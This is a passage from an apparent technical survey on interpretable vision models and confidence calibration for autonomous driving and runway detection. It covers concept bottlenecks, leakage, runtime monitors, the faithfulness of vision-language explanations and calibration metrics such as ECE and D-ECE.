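$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ is a list of concept scores and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. In a car's perception system, $g$ might score "has wheels", "has handlebars" and "person is sitting", and $f$ might combine the scores into "cyclist". If $f$ is a weighted sum, anyone can work out how much each concept contributed. A user who notices a wrong score can also correct it and run $f$ again. However, the developer needs training images labelled with every concept as well as the final answer.

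Prototype networks explain their outputs with examples instead of names. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues trained networks to recognise 200 species of bird. For each species, the network learns ten prototypes, each corresponding to a patch of a training picture. Given a new picture, it measures how closely some part of it resembles each prototype, then scores each species with a weighted sum of the similarities. The explanation is a set of matched patches, such as the new bird's head next to a similar head from the training set. But the network measures similarity between its internal vectors, and people may not agree that the matched patches look alike. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise too faint to notice, or ordinary image compression, could change which patches the network treats as similar.

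Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind the bird networks, made the general case for such designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. If it matches on 90% of inputs, the user doesn't know whether the present case is among the other 10%. She also argues that interpretable models don't generally require giving up accuracy, partly because developers who understand a model's mistakes can fix them.

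Her first argument works well against simple stand-ins for a model, such as those LIME fits, but less well against a gradient, which describes the model itself accurately, if narrowly. Her second argument is an empirical claim, and its best support comes from tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records, rather than from pixels.

For images, the evidence is mixed. The prototype networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were based on. Koh and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks graded arthritis in knee X-rays slightly better than an ordinary network, but misidentified about 20% to 24% of birds, compared with 17% or 18% for ordinary networks. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the choice of concepts limits how far a model can avoid this trade-off. Radiologists grade arthritic knees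 by features such as bone spurs, so a short list covers most of what the task needs. A complete list for "pedestrian" would be much harder to write, since a pedestrian may be carrying an umbrella, pushing a pram or half hidden behind a van.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no, and this undermines the explanation. Suppose a network's score for "has wheels" is 0.93 for bicycles in daylight and 0.91 for bicycles at night. Both scores mean yes, but $f$ can use the difference to distinguish day from night and adjust the label accordingly. The user would still read that the label depended on wheels.

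*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a task of deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Only two concepts are used, each indicating whether the image shows one particular digit. For the other eight digits, both concepts are absent, so the true concept labels don't help tell odd from even. A classifier can still become quite accurate by using the predicted concept scores, because they preserve some of the structure of the image.

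Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of the concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the network's version of it, $Y$ is the label, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can also leak information about other concepts. Some designs even include a deliberate bypass: *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes models with an additional layer that carries whatever the named concepts miss.

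Accurate concept scores don't rule out leakage, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The paper proposes a test that starts with the concepts least correlated with the label. One simple classifier predicts the label from the true values of these concepts, and another predicts it from the network's scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

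One remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the bicycle example, 0.93 and 0.91 both become 1, which removes the information about the time of day. However, rounding does not fix a bypass, and it can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Part of the accuracy of bottlenecks with unrounded scores may therefore come from leakage, which makes their results weaker evidence for Rudin's second argument. Even a bottleneck without leakage can mislead, because a score for "fluid in the lung" may depend on the mark that a hospital's portable X-ray machine prints in the corner.

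### Concepts found inside a trained network

The developer of a bottleneck has to choose its concepts before training. In their 2026 paper on runway images, Valentin and colleagues instead looked for concepts that a network had already learned. Their network divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and computes an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, for each patch. For each corner of the runway, a final step scores every patch and takes a weighted average of the patches' positions. This step has only about 1,500 parameters, so the network has to do nearly all the work of recognising a runway when it computes the embeddings.

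The individual numbers in an embedding don't correspond to things that people could name. Valentin and colleagues assume that the network represents a feature, such as an edge of the tarmac, as a direction: a fixed pattern of 384 numbers that it adds to the embedding when the feature is present. They also assume that each patch contains only a few features. Each embedding $z$ is then approximately

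$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512} d_{512},$$

where $d_1$ to $d_{512}$ are the directions and at most eight of the coefficients $x_1$ to $x_{512}$ differ from zero.

Sparse dictionary learning searches for the directions and the coefficients at the same time. The researchers used K-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between choosing at most eight directions for each embedding, with the directions held fixed, and adjusting the directions to reduce the remaining error. They ran it on about 237,000 embeddings, mostly from the patches that mattered most to the final step, because background patches would otherwise have dominated the data. Eight directions per patch reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the embeddings.

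The algorithm doesn't name the directions it finds, which are the components that Valentin and colleagues sorted into content and style. Content is the half that appears most evenly across the four image sources, and style is the rest. To measure evenness, they calculated how often each direction was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. For example, a direction active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches gets about 0.14, while one active in 18%, 1%, 1% and 0% has the same mean but gets about 1.5.

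To measure how far the output rests on a direction, the researchers multiplied the direction's effect on the patch scores by the average size of its coefficient:

$$\text{score}_j = \lVert W d_j \rVert \times \mathbb{E}\,|x_j|,$$

where $W$ contains the weights of the final step. The 82% reliance on content is the content directions' share of the total of these scores. The paper's abstract calls it "almost all", which is generous when nearly a fifth falls on style.

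The measure is also indirect. The final step compares patches with one another, so a direction that is equally strong in every patch adds to the total but raises all the scores equally and does not affect the corners. A more direct test, which Valentin and colleagues leave to future work, would remove one direction at a time and check whether the corners move. They also acknowledge that four image sources may not cover all variations in style. For example, if every source shows clear skies, a direction that depends on clear skies will count as content.

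### Monitoring the concepts in flight

Valentin and colleagues also use the directions to decide during flight whether to discard an output. They call an image out of model scope if its embeddings lack the features on which the network normally relies. Their runtime monitor, a component that can reject outputs during operation, averages the embeddings of the patches, giving more weight to those that the final step used most. It breaks this average down into at most eight directions and computes

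$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \leq 0,\ \beta_j \geq 0.$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if direction $j$ is active and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability that the image is in scope. Because $b$ can't be positive and the weights $\beta_j$ can't be negative, the monitor tends to reject an image unless it detects familiar features, and no active feature can lower the probability. A penalty during fitting sets most of the weights to zero. In the paper's highlighted version, 34 directions remain, of which 78% are content.

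For the test, the researchers cut two kinds of crop from the same images. One kind contained the runway, and the other left all four corners outside the frame, so the network couldn't find them. The monitor achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose three good crops score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three bad ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs, only 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

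An AUROC of 0.96 means that the monitor ranks about one pair in 25 in the wrong order. A pilot can't work out from this figure how many good outputs the monitor would discard, because that depends on the threshold. The test is also rather easy, because the researchers fitted the monitor to crops of the same two kinds, and a missing runway is a much more obvious problem than a runway with unfamiliar markings. The results don't show that the monitor's score falls when the network places the corners badly. Unlike with most other monitors, an investigator could see which features were missing when this one rejected an image.

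The paper lists several things that certification would still require. Nobody has specified which directions should count as content for this task, so there is nothing to compare the 34 directions with. Nobody has analysed whether the dictionary covers everything important in the embeddings, or checked whether the directions are stable when the developer retrains the network. The main figures were similar across five random seeds, but different directions can produce similar totals. An authority that had reviewed one version's directions might therefore have to start again with the next version.

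### Explanations in sentences

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text, so they can give reasons in ordinary sentences. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses such a model for driving. Before it outputs a path for the car, it writes a short "chain of causation", for instance that the car should move left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. NVIDIA prepared its own training sentences because existing datasets often gave vague causes, such as sunny weather, or mentioned events that happened later in the video.

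The company presents readable reasons as an advantage of the design and reports that further training improved their quality by 45%. Another AI model judged the quality, so the figure mainly shows that the reasons became more plausible to that model. The sentence about the truck contains a decision and a claim about the scene. The claim may be false, or it may be true but unrelated to how the system reached its output. Researchers have tested for both failures.

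### Whether the sentences are true

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 vision-language models on questions about road scenes, sometimes without the image. The models scored about as well without images as with clear ones. The way researchers build and score such tests partly explains this. In the dataset the team started from, about 79% of the answers about the car's own future movement were "going straight", so a model could do well without the image, and the team had to rebalance the questions. But the models also gave plausible explanations for scenes they had never received, and they mentioned damage to an image only when asked about it.

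*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six fairly small open models with yes-or-no questions. The researchers added fog, rain or snow to clear pictures, which changed the answers in only 29% of cases on average, from 13% for the least sensitive model to 39% for the most. Some answers should stay the same, since fog doesn't change whether there is a junction ahead, but the least sensitive model also got only 37% of answers right on clear scenes. The researchers then asked some of the models to explain answers from cases that had gone wrong. Correct explanations referred to things in the picture, while incorrect ones tended to cite general safety rules or invented details such as a wet road. Because the researchers selected failures, this doesn't show how common such inventions are.

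Sentences are easier to check if they follow a fixed form. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a fact sheet for each scene, and compared its entries with maps and labels. They used 800 real scenes and 800 with computer-generated images. The model belongs to the same NVIDIA family as the one inside Alpamayo-R1.

| Entry on the fact sheet | Real scenes | Generated scenes |
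|---|---|---|
| Red lights that the model reported | 65% | 89% |
| Reported red lights that existed | 77% | 87% |
| Vehicles ahead that the model reported | 86% | 92% |
| Distance to the next required stop correct within 2 metres | 72% | 79% |
| Required stops that the model reported as clear road | 20% | 11% |

The model missed about a third of real red lights and reported the road clear at one in five required stops. In real scenes, its median error for the distance to the next stop was 1 metre, but the mean error was almost 12 metres, so a minority of the entries must have been badly wrong. Further training made the entries on traffic lights and distant vehicles more accurate. Results were better for the generated scenes in every row, which is a reason for caution about tests that use only simulated images.

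A model also has to pick out the objects that matter. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a typical scene contains a green light that lets the car proceed, a pedestrian who would matter only after stepping into the road, and a parked car that doesn't matter. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions about such differences correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The answer key is imperfect evidence, because a language model drafted the underlying scene descriptions and human reviewers had to correct 46% of them.

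### Whether the system used the reasons it gave

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' stated reasons changed when objects were edited out of camera images. The researchers erased objects that the models had cited as reasons, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. None of the three models in this test still cited the missing object afterward. This is good evidence that the models' references to objects depend on the images. It doesn't show that the explanations include everything the models rely on, because the researchers removed only objects that the explanations had already mentioned.

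The team also changed the text while leaving the images alone. In one experiment, they replaced the stated reason with its opposite, such as saying the way ahead was clear when the model had reported a pedestrian in the crosswalk. They measured how far this moved the planned path, beyond the effect of merely rewording the text. The shift was about 3% of that caused by blanking the cameras for Alpamayo-R1, and 18% for its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking the cameras is an extreme intervention, so even a small percentage could matter. Still, Alpamayo-R1's planned path seems to depend very little on whether its text mentions a pedestrian. The image can affect the text and the path separately, so a true sentence about the scene may not be the reason for the path.

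Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a faithful chain of reasoning as one in which each step affects the output only through the steps after it. They train a second model to check whether the scene description matches the image and whether each later step fits what came before. They show that a faithful system would pass these checks if the checker made no mistakes, so the checks can expose some bad explanations. They also show that the checks can't certify good explanations, because an unfaithful system could pass by writing a consistent account and computing its output some other way. Concept bottlenecks have the same bypass problem.

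Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by passing their fact sheet to a fixed rule, which rejects any planned path that contradicts an entry. A reviewer can see exactly which stated fact caused each rejection, so that part of the explanation is faithful by design. The facts are less reliable. In one test, the rule changed the path in 1,221 frames, and a simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of them. If the model misses a red light, the rule leaves the path unchanged, and the reviewer has no intervention to examine.

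## Confidence scores and calibration

People who can't check a system's reasons may still want to know how often outputs like this one are right. Most classifiers and detectors attach a confidence score to each output, but outputs with a score of 0.94 aren't necessarily right 94% of the time. Engineers have to measure how often outputs with a given score are right, and they often have to correct the scores to match.

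### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a car's network gives an image logits of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car". The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. "Pedestrian" therefore gets a score of 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. This is the highest of the three scores, so it becomes the confidence score.

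The formula does not take into account how often the network is right. The scores are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 would also give the top class a score of 0.94, although all three are low. And because the scores must add up to 1, the network has to divide that total among pedestrian, cyclist and car even when the picture shows a letterbox.

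Training does push the scores towards real frequencies, up to a point. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the score of the correct class. Suppose a network with two classes is right on 90% of some group of images and gives its answer the same score $p$ on all of them. Its average loss is

$$-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p$ is 0.9. An honest score therefore gives the lowest loss. However, the algorithm minimises the loss on the training images, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of those correctly. The best score on them is then close to 1. Doubling the logits in the pedestrian example to 8, 2 and 0 doesn't change the label, but it raises the score to 0.997 and cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003. The network keeps this habit on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

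*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with 110 layers that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, the share of test images it labelled wrongly fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images rose as its confidence scores became less reliable. Deeper and wider networks also had less reliable scores in the experiments, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that size was the cause.

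### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies. For a predicted label $\hat{Y}$, a true label $Y$ and a confidence score $\hat{P}$, this means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Nobody can check this directly, because a test set contains few outputs with a score of exactly 0.8137. Engineers instead sort the outputs into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

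$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number, acc is the share that were right and conf is the average score. An invented test with 1,000 images and three bins might look like this:

| Range of scores | Outputs | Average score | Share right | Gap | Contribution to the ECE |
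|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.08, or 8%. The scores are too low in the bottom bin and too high in the other two. Comparing the average score of all the outputs (0.795) with the share that were right (0.755) would give a gap of only 4 points, because these errors partly cancel. Errors can also cancel within a bin, so the ECE depends on where the tester draws the bin boundaries. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the measure's main limitations, along with its sensitivity to small test sets.

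*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) notes that the expected calibration error (ECE) favours bins with many examples, which makes it less informative in safety-critical work. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who might demand that a system outline nothing in a CT image unless it is 99.5% certain. Even a low ECE of 1% is compatible with scores of 0.995 that are right only 98.5% of the time, in which case the doctor would get three times as many errors as the score suggests.

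### Sharpness

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that the scores separate safer outputs from riskier ones. A detector that is right 90% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.90 has a low ECE, but its scores don't show which outputs are more likely to be wrong. A second detector, also right 90% of the time, gives 800 of its 1,000 outputs a score of 0.99 and the other 200 a score of 0.54, and both scores are accurate. It makes about 8 errors in the larger group and 92 in the smaller one, so a person who checks only the 200 low-scoring outputs will see nearly all the errors.

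Both detectors have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.09 for the constant detector and about 0.058 for the other. The second detector would also have a better negative log-likelihood. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. But they mix calibration with accuracy and sharpness, so an engineer can't tell from a poor score which of these to work on.

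### Repairing the scores

The simplest common fix is temperature scaling. After training, engineers divide all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 1.6 and 1, so the score for "pedestrian" falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The label stays the same, because dividing by a positive number can't change which logit is largest.

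Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training. The network misclassifies some of these images, so inflated scores raise the negative log-likelihood. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Guo and colleagues found that this single-parameter method worked better than more flexible ones on most of their image datasets. They assumed that later images would come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

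Platt scaling adds a second number. It applies to scores that a system computes separately for each class, as many detectors do, with the sigmoid function $\sigma$ in place of softmax:

$$p = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. A logit of 0 then always gives a score of 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct that score if outputs scored 0.5 are right only 40% of the time. Platt scaling can correct it by shifting all the logits down.

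Either repair, applied in the same way to every output, keeps these scores in the same order as long as $a$ is positive. A false detection that outranked a true one still does afterwards. The repair makes the scores better match how often outputs are correct, but it adds no new information about which outputs are wrong. It can also change what a car does. At a temperature of 2, a detection with a score of 0.2 rises to 0.33, so software that discards everything below 0.3 would now keep it. Engineers therefore have to set such thresholds again after a repair.

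### Calibrating a detector

A classifier gives one answer per image, so testers can count how often it is right. A detector may return hundreds of boxes, and *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains that it is therefore natural to sort detections into bins instead of whole images. The tester also can't use ordinary accuracy, which gives credit for correctly finding nothing. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) asks how many non-objects there are in an empty image. The detection calibration error (D-ECE) avoids this by comparing scores with precision, the share of detections that match a real object:

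$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|D_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{precision}(D_b) - \text{conf}(D_b)\big|,$$

where $D_b$ is the set of detections in bin $b$.

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured this for the LiDAR-camera detector whose attention maps they had tested. They split the nuScenes validation set in sequence, using 30% to fit the calibration methods and 70% to measure the results, and discarded detections with scores below 0.3. The D-ECE was 11.6% before calibration, 1.6% after temperature scaling and 1.0% after Platt scaling. Neither method changed the detector's accuracy.

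This is a large improvement for very little work. Dividing the data in sequence also makes the test more convincing than a random split, which would put many almost identical neighbouring video frames on both sides. But both parts still come from the same cities and sensors. The team calibrated the version in its research car separately, on its own recordings, so the 1.0% doesn't apply to the car.

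*Beyond Classification* (2023) lists some of the choices that also affect the figure: how many boxes the detector returns, the score below which the tester ignores a box, and how closely a box must fit the object to count as correct. The 2025 review points out that detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero. Including them fills one bin with easy cases and can make the average look better, while leaving them out means the figure doesn't cover them.

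*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a real object. It also uses a stricter measure that grades each detection by position, from 1 for a perfect match down to 0 at a distance of 2 metres, so a box that is 1.5 metres off gets 0.25. For a camera-only detector, one calibration method reduced the ordinary calibration error (D-ECE) from 8.6% to 3.0%, but the stricter error fell only from 27.2% to 22.9%. After calibration, this detector's confidence scores are a good guide to whether an object is roughly where the box is, but not to how accurately the box is placed.

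### Uncertainty about positions

To assess a position, a network can output a standard deviation $\sigma$ along with its estimate, as the landing network does for the corners of the runway. No training image has a label for the right standard deviation. The network can learn one anyway if the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Apart from a constant, this is

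$$L = \frac{(\hat{x} - x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the estimated position and $x$ the true one. Sicking and colleagues trace this kind of output to work by Nix and Weigend in 1994. The first term punishes errors that are large compared with $\sigma$, and the second punishes a large $\sigma$. If the estimate is 2 metres off, the loss is 2.0 for a $\sigma$ of 1 metre, 1.19 for 2 metres and 1.51 for 4 metres, so the best choice is the size of the actual error. The network can't know its error on a particular image, since it would then correct the estimate. It learns the typical error on images that look similar.

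Engineers can check a detector's uncertainty estimates by counting how often the true value lies inside the predicted interval. If a detector estimates that a cyclist is 20 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 21 metres, or 1.96 standard deviations either way. Over many detections, 95% of the true positions should lie in such intervals. If only 80% do and the errors are bell-shaped, the standard deviations are too small by a factor of about 1.5, and engineers can correct them by dividing by a temperature of about 0.65. To compute the miscalibration area, they repeat the check for every level from 0% to 100% and average the gaps between expected and actual coverage.

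In the LiDAR-camera detector, the average gap for positions was already small, at 1.2 percentage points, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.8. For the direction an object faces, the gap fell only from 7.3 to 6.7. Directions need a different distribution because they wrap around, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same. These tests use only detections that match a real object, so a box too far off to match anything counts as a false alarm, and the coverage figures leave out its position error.

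Coverage can be right even when the standard deviations contain little information. The simplest method in *Query2Uncertainty* ignores the image and calculates the uncertainty of a position only from the object's class and distance. For the camera-only detector on clean data, the average gap in coverage was 2.4 points with this formula, 4.4 points with the network's own standard deviations and 1.7 points after the researchers scaled those for each class. When they simulated snow, fog and other faults in the sensor data, the gap grew to 7.4 points for the formula but only to 3.8 for the scaled standard deviations. The formula can't adjust for conditions such as fog, and the test on clean data barely showed this weakness.

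### Newer models and changed conditions

Vision models can no longer be assumed to show the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues reported in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that their confidence scores were too low. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the images but had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%.

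Confidence scores that are too low send doctors cases they didn't need to see, though Hekler and colleagues suggest that caution may be an advantage in medicine. To raise the scores, engineers have to use a temperature below 1, which can make the scores too high in poor conditions. Bad weather or a poor camera usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers the scores, so an underconfident network's scores may become about right without any correction. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time when it gives a score of 0.80 on clear images, and engineers rescale the scores so that 0.80 becomes 0.90. In fog, the original score is 0.75 and the network is right 75% of the time, but the rescaled score is 0.85, which is too high.

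Hekler and colleagues observed this effect when they applied 19 kinds of damage to the photographs at five levels of severity. For EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level and 3.4 points at the highest, compared with leaving the scores unadjusted. The results differed on four sets of medical images, including chest X-rays and retinal scans, where the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers. When the researchers damaged the pictures of skin lesions, the calibration error again rose along with the error rate, even for the newer designs. Choosing a network for a hospital because its scores were reliable on ImageNet would therefore be risky.

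Roschewitz and colleagues studied real changes in images instead of artificial damage. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from, for example, a different mammography scanner or another hospital's X-ray department. Classifiers built on foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Adding some photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set also helped, probably because the fitting then has to lower the scores for images that the network can't classify. On several tasks, better calibration under the new conditions came with worse calibration under the old ones, so a developer may have to decide which matters more.

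The calibration of vision-language models varies just as much from task to task. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model not trained for the specific tasks had an average ECE of 4.4% over ten sets of images, but individual results ranged from 1.6% to 9.1%.

For detectors, *Query2Uncertainty* fitted corrections to the confidence scores on scenes from Boston and tested them in Singapore. The camera-only detector had a detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of 10.1% without correction, 8.5% with temperature scaling and 5.1% with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to corrected ones using a step function that never decreases. A version that also accounted for how closely each object resembled the training data reached 3.6%. The corrections still helped in the new city, but the ordinary ones left considerable error. A certificate that a detector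 is calibrated would need to state the conditions under which its calibration was measured.

### Good averages and bad subgroups

Confidence scores can be well calibrated across all of a system's outputs but badly calibrated for some of them. Suppose a car's network labels pictures of things near the road and gives 10,000 of its labels a confidence score of 0.9. Of these, 200 are for pictures of children at night.

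| Pictures | Labels with a score of 0.9 | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children at night | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 8,918 | 91% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

Taken together, the labels are perfectly calibrated, so they add nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE). Yet 118 of the 200 children are mislabelled, perhaps as "post" or "bin", with a score of 0.9. A single temperature fitted to all 10,000 labels can't fix this, because it would change every score of 0.9 in the same way.

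Real detectors show a similar effect. nuScenes contains far more cars than bicycles, so the common classes dominate an ordinary average. *Query2Uncertainty* therefore gives each of the ten classes equal weight. By this measure, a LiDAR detector had a D-ECE of 15.5%. Platt scaling with the same two numbers for every class reduced it to 10.1%. Using separate numbers for each class reduced it to 2.3%, so most of the error that remained after the shared scaling came from differences between the classes.

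Precision can also vary with a detection's position in the image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore introduced the D-ECE, which bins detections by the position and size of the box as well as by score. In one comparison, a recalibration method that used position had a worse ordinary ECE than one that ignored it, 2.2% against 1.1%. The ordinary ECE does not show improvements in separate regions of the image.

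Testers can measure calibration for any group of objects if they have enough labelled examples. But five kinds of road user, three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three ranges of distance and three degrees of occlusion make 540 groups. A test set of 10,000 objects would have fewer than 19 per group on average, and far fewer for the rare ones. With 19 examples, the measured share of correct outputs can easily be off by 10 percentage points through chance alone. Someone has to decide in advance which groups matter most and collect more data for them.

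Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, propose deriving these groups from an analysis of what could cause a crash. The safety requirements would then set separate uncertainty limits for different driving situations. They treat test-set accuracy as one input to the uncertainty estimate, alongside others such as how well the test set represents real road conditions. This approach is a much better basis for approval than a single calibration error, but it requires far more work from the developer.

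### Objects without a score

The most serious gap is that a detector scores only the objects it finds, so a planner gets no signal to be cautious about the objects the detector misses. Suppose a set of test images shows 100 pedestrians, and the detector returns 60 boxes, all with a score of 0.9, of which 54 contain a pedestrian. Its precision is 90%, so its D-ECE is zero, although it missed 46 people. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that such misses are likely to affect safety more than false alarms.

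*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) includes missed objects in its calibration measure by treating each one as a detection with a score of zero. This would expose the detector in the example, and it seems clearly better for comparing detectors before approval. But the method works only because people have marked every pedestrian in the test images. Those labels don't exist on the road, so the driver still gets no warning when the detector misses a pedestrian.

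Detectors can lose objects because of how they score boxes. They often propose several overlapping boxes for one object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes how a badly placed box with a higher score can cause the detector to delete a well-placed one, and the object may then be lost. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because it doesn't change how the boxes rank. Detectors also lose objects whose boxes score too low. Beemelmanns and colleagues' cutoff of 0.3 would remove a pedestrian with a score of 0.25, who would then be left out of the calibration error and wouldn't appear on the dashboard.

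A system that labels every pixel or every patch of ground has an advantage here, because it must also score the parts it considers empty. If it reports "clear road" with a score of 0.97, testers can check how often the road really was clear. However, averaging can hide errors even more in these systems, since a distant child may cover a few dozen pixels among millions that show only tarmac and sky.

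## Recognising outputs that should not be relied on

Engineers calibrate a detector's confidence scores against its past outputs, so the calibration only covers inputs like those in the calibration set. If that set contains no bathtubs and a van passes the car's camera with one on its trailer, the detector can still give a very high score, even though nobody has measured how often it is right about bathtubs.

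### Why the score can be high

Suppose a simple classifier separates cyclists from pedestrians by a single feature, the object's width divided by its height. In the training images this ratio $r$ is about 0.4 for pedestrians and 1.2 for cyclists seen from the side, and training produces the following score for "cyclist":

$$p = \sigma\big(5(r - 0.8)\big).$$

A typical pedestrian gets a cyclist score of 0.12 and a typical cyclist gets 0.88. A park bench with a ratio of 3 gets 0.99998, even though it looks nothing like a cyclist. The score depends only on how far an object lies beyond the boundary between the two classes, and the bench lies very far beyond it. Deep networks use many more features and have more complicated boundaries, but the loss only penalises errors on the training images, so training does little to control the scores away from those images.

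*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes two ways an input can be unfamiliar. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, for example when a model trained on daytime images runs at night. In a semantic shift, the things are new, such as a road sign that wasn't in the training images. A car may need to respond differently to a blurred sign and an unfamiliar type of sign, so a single alarm that covers both cases may not give the planning software enough information.

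### Comparing several networks

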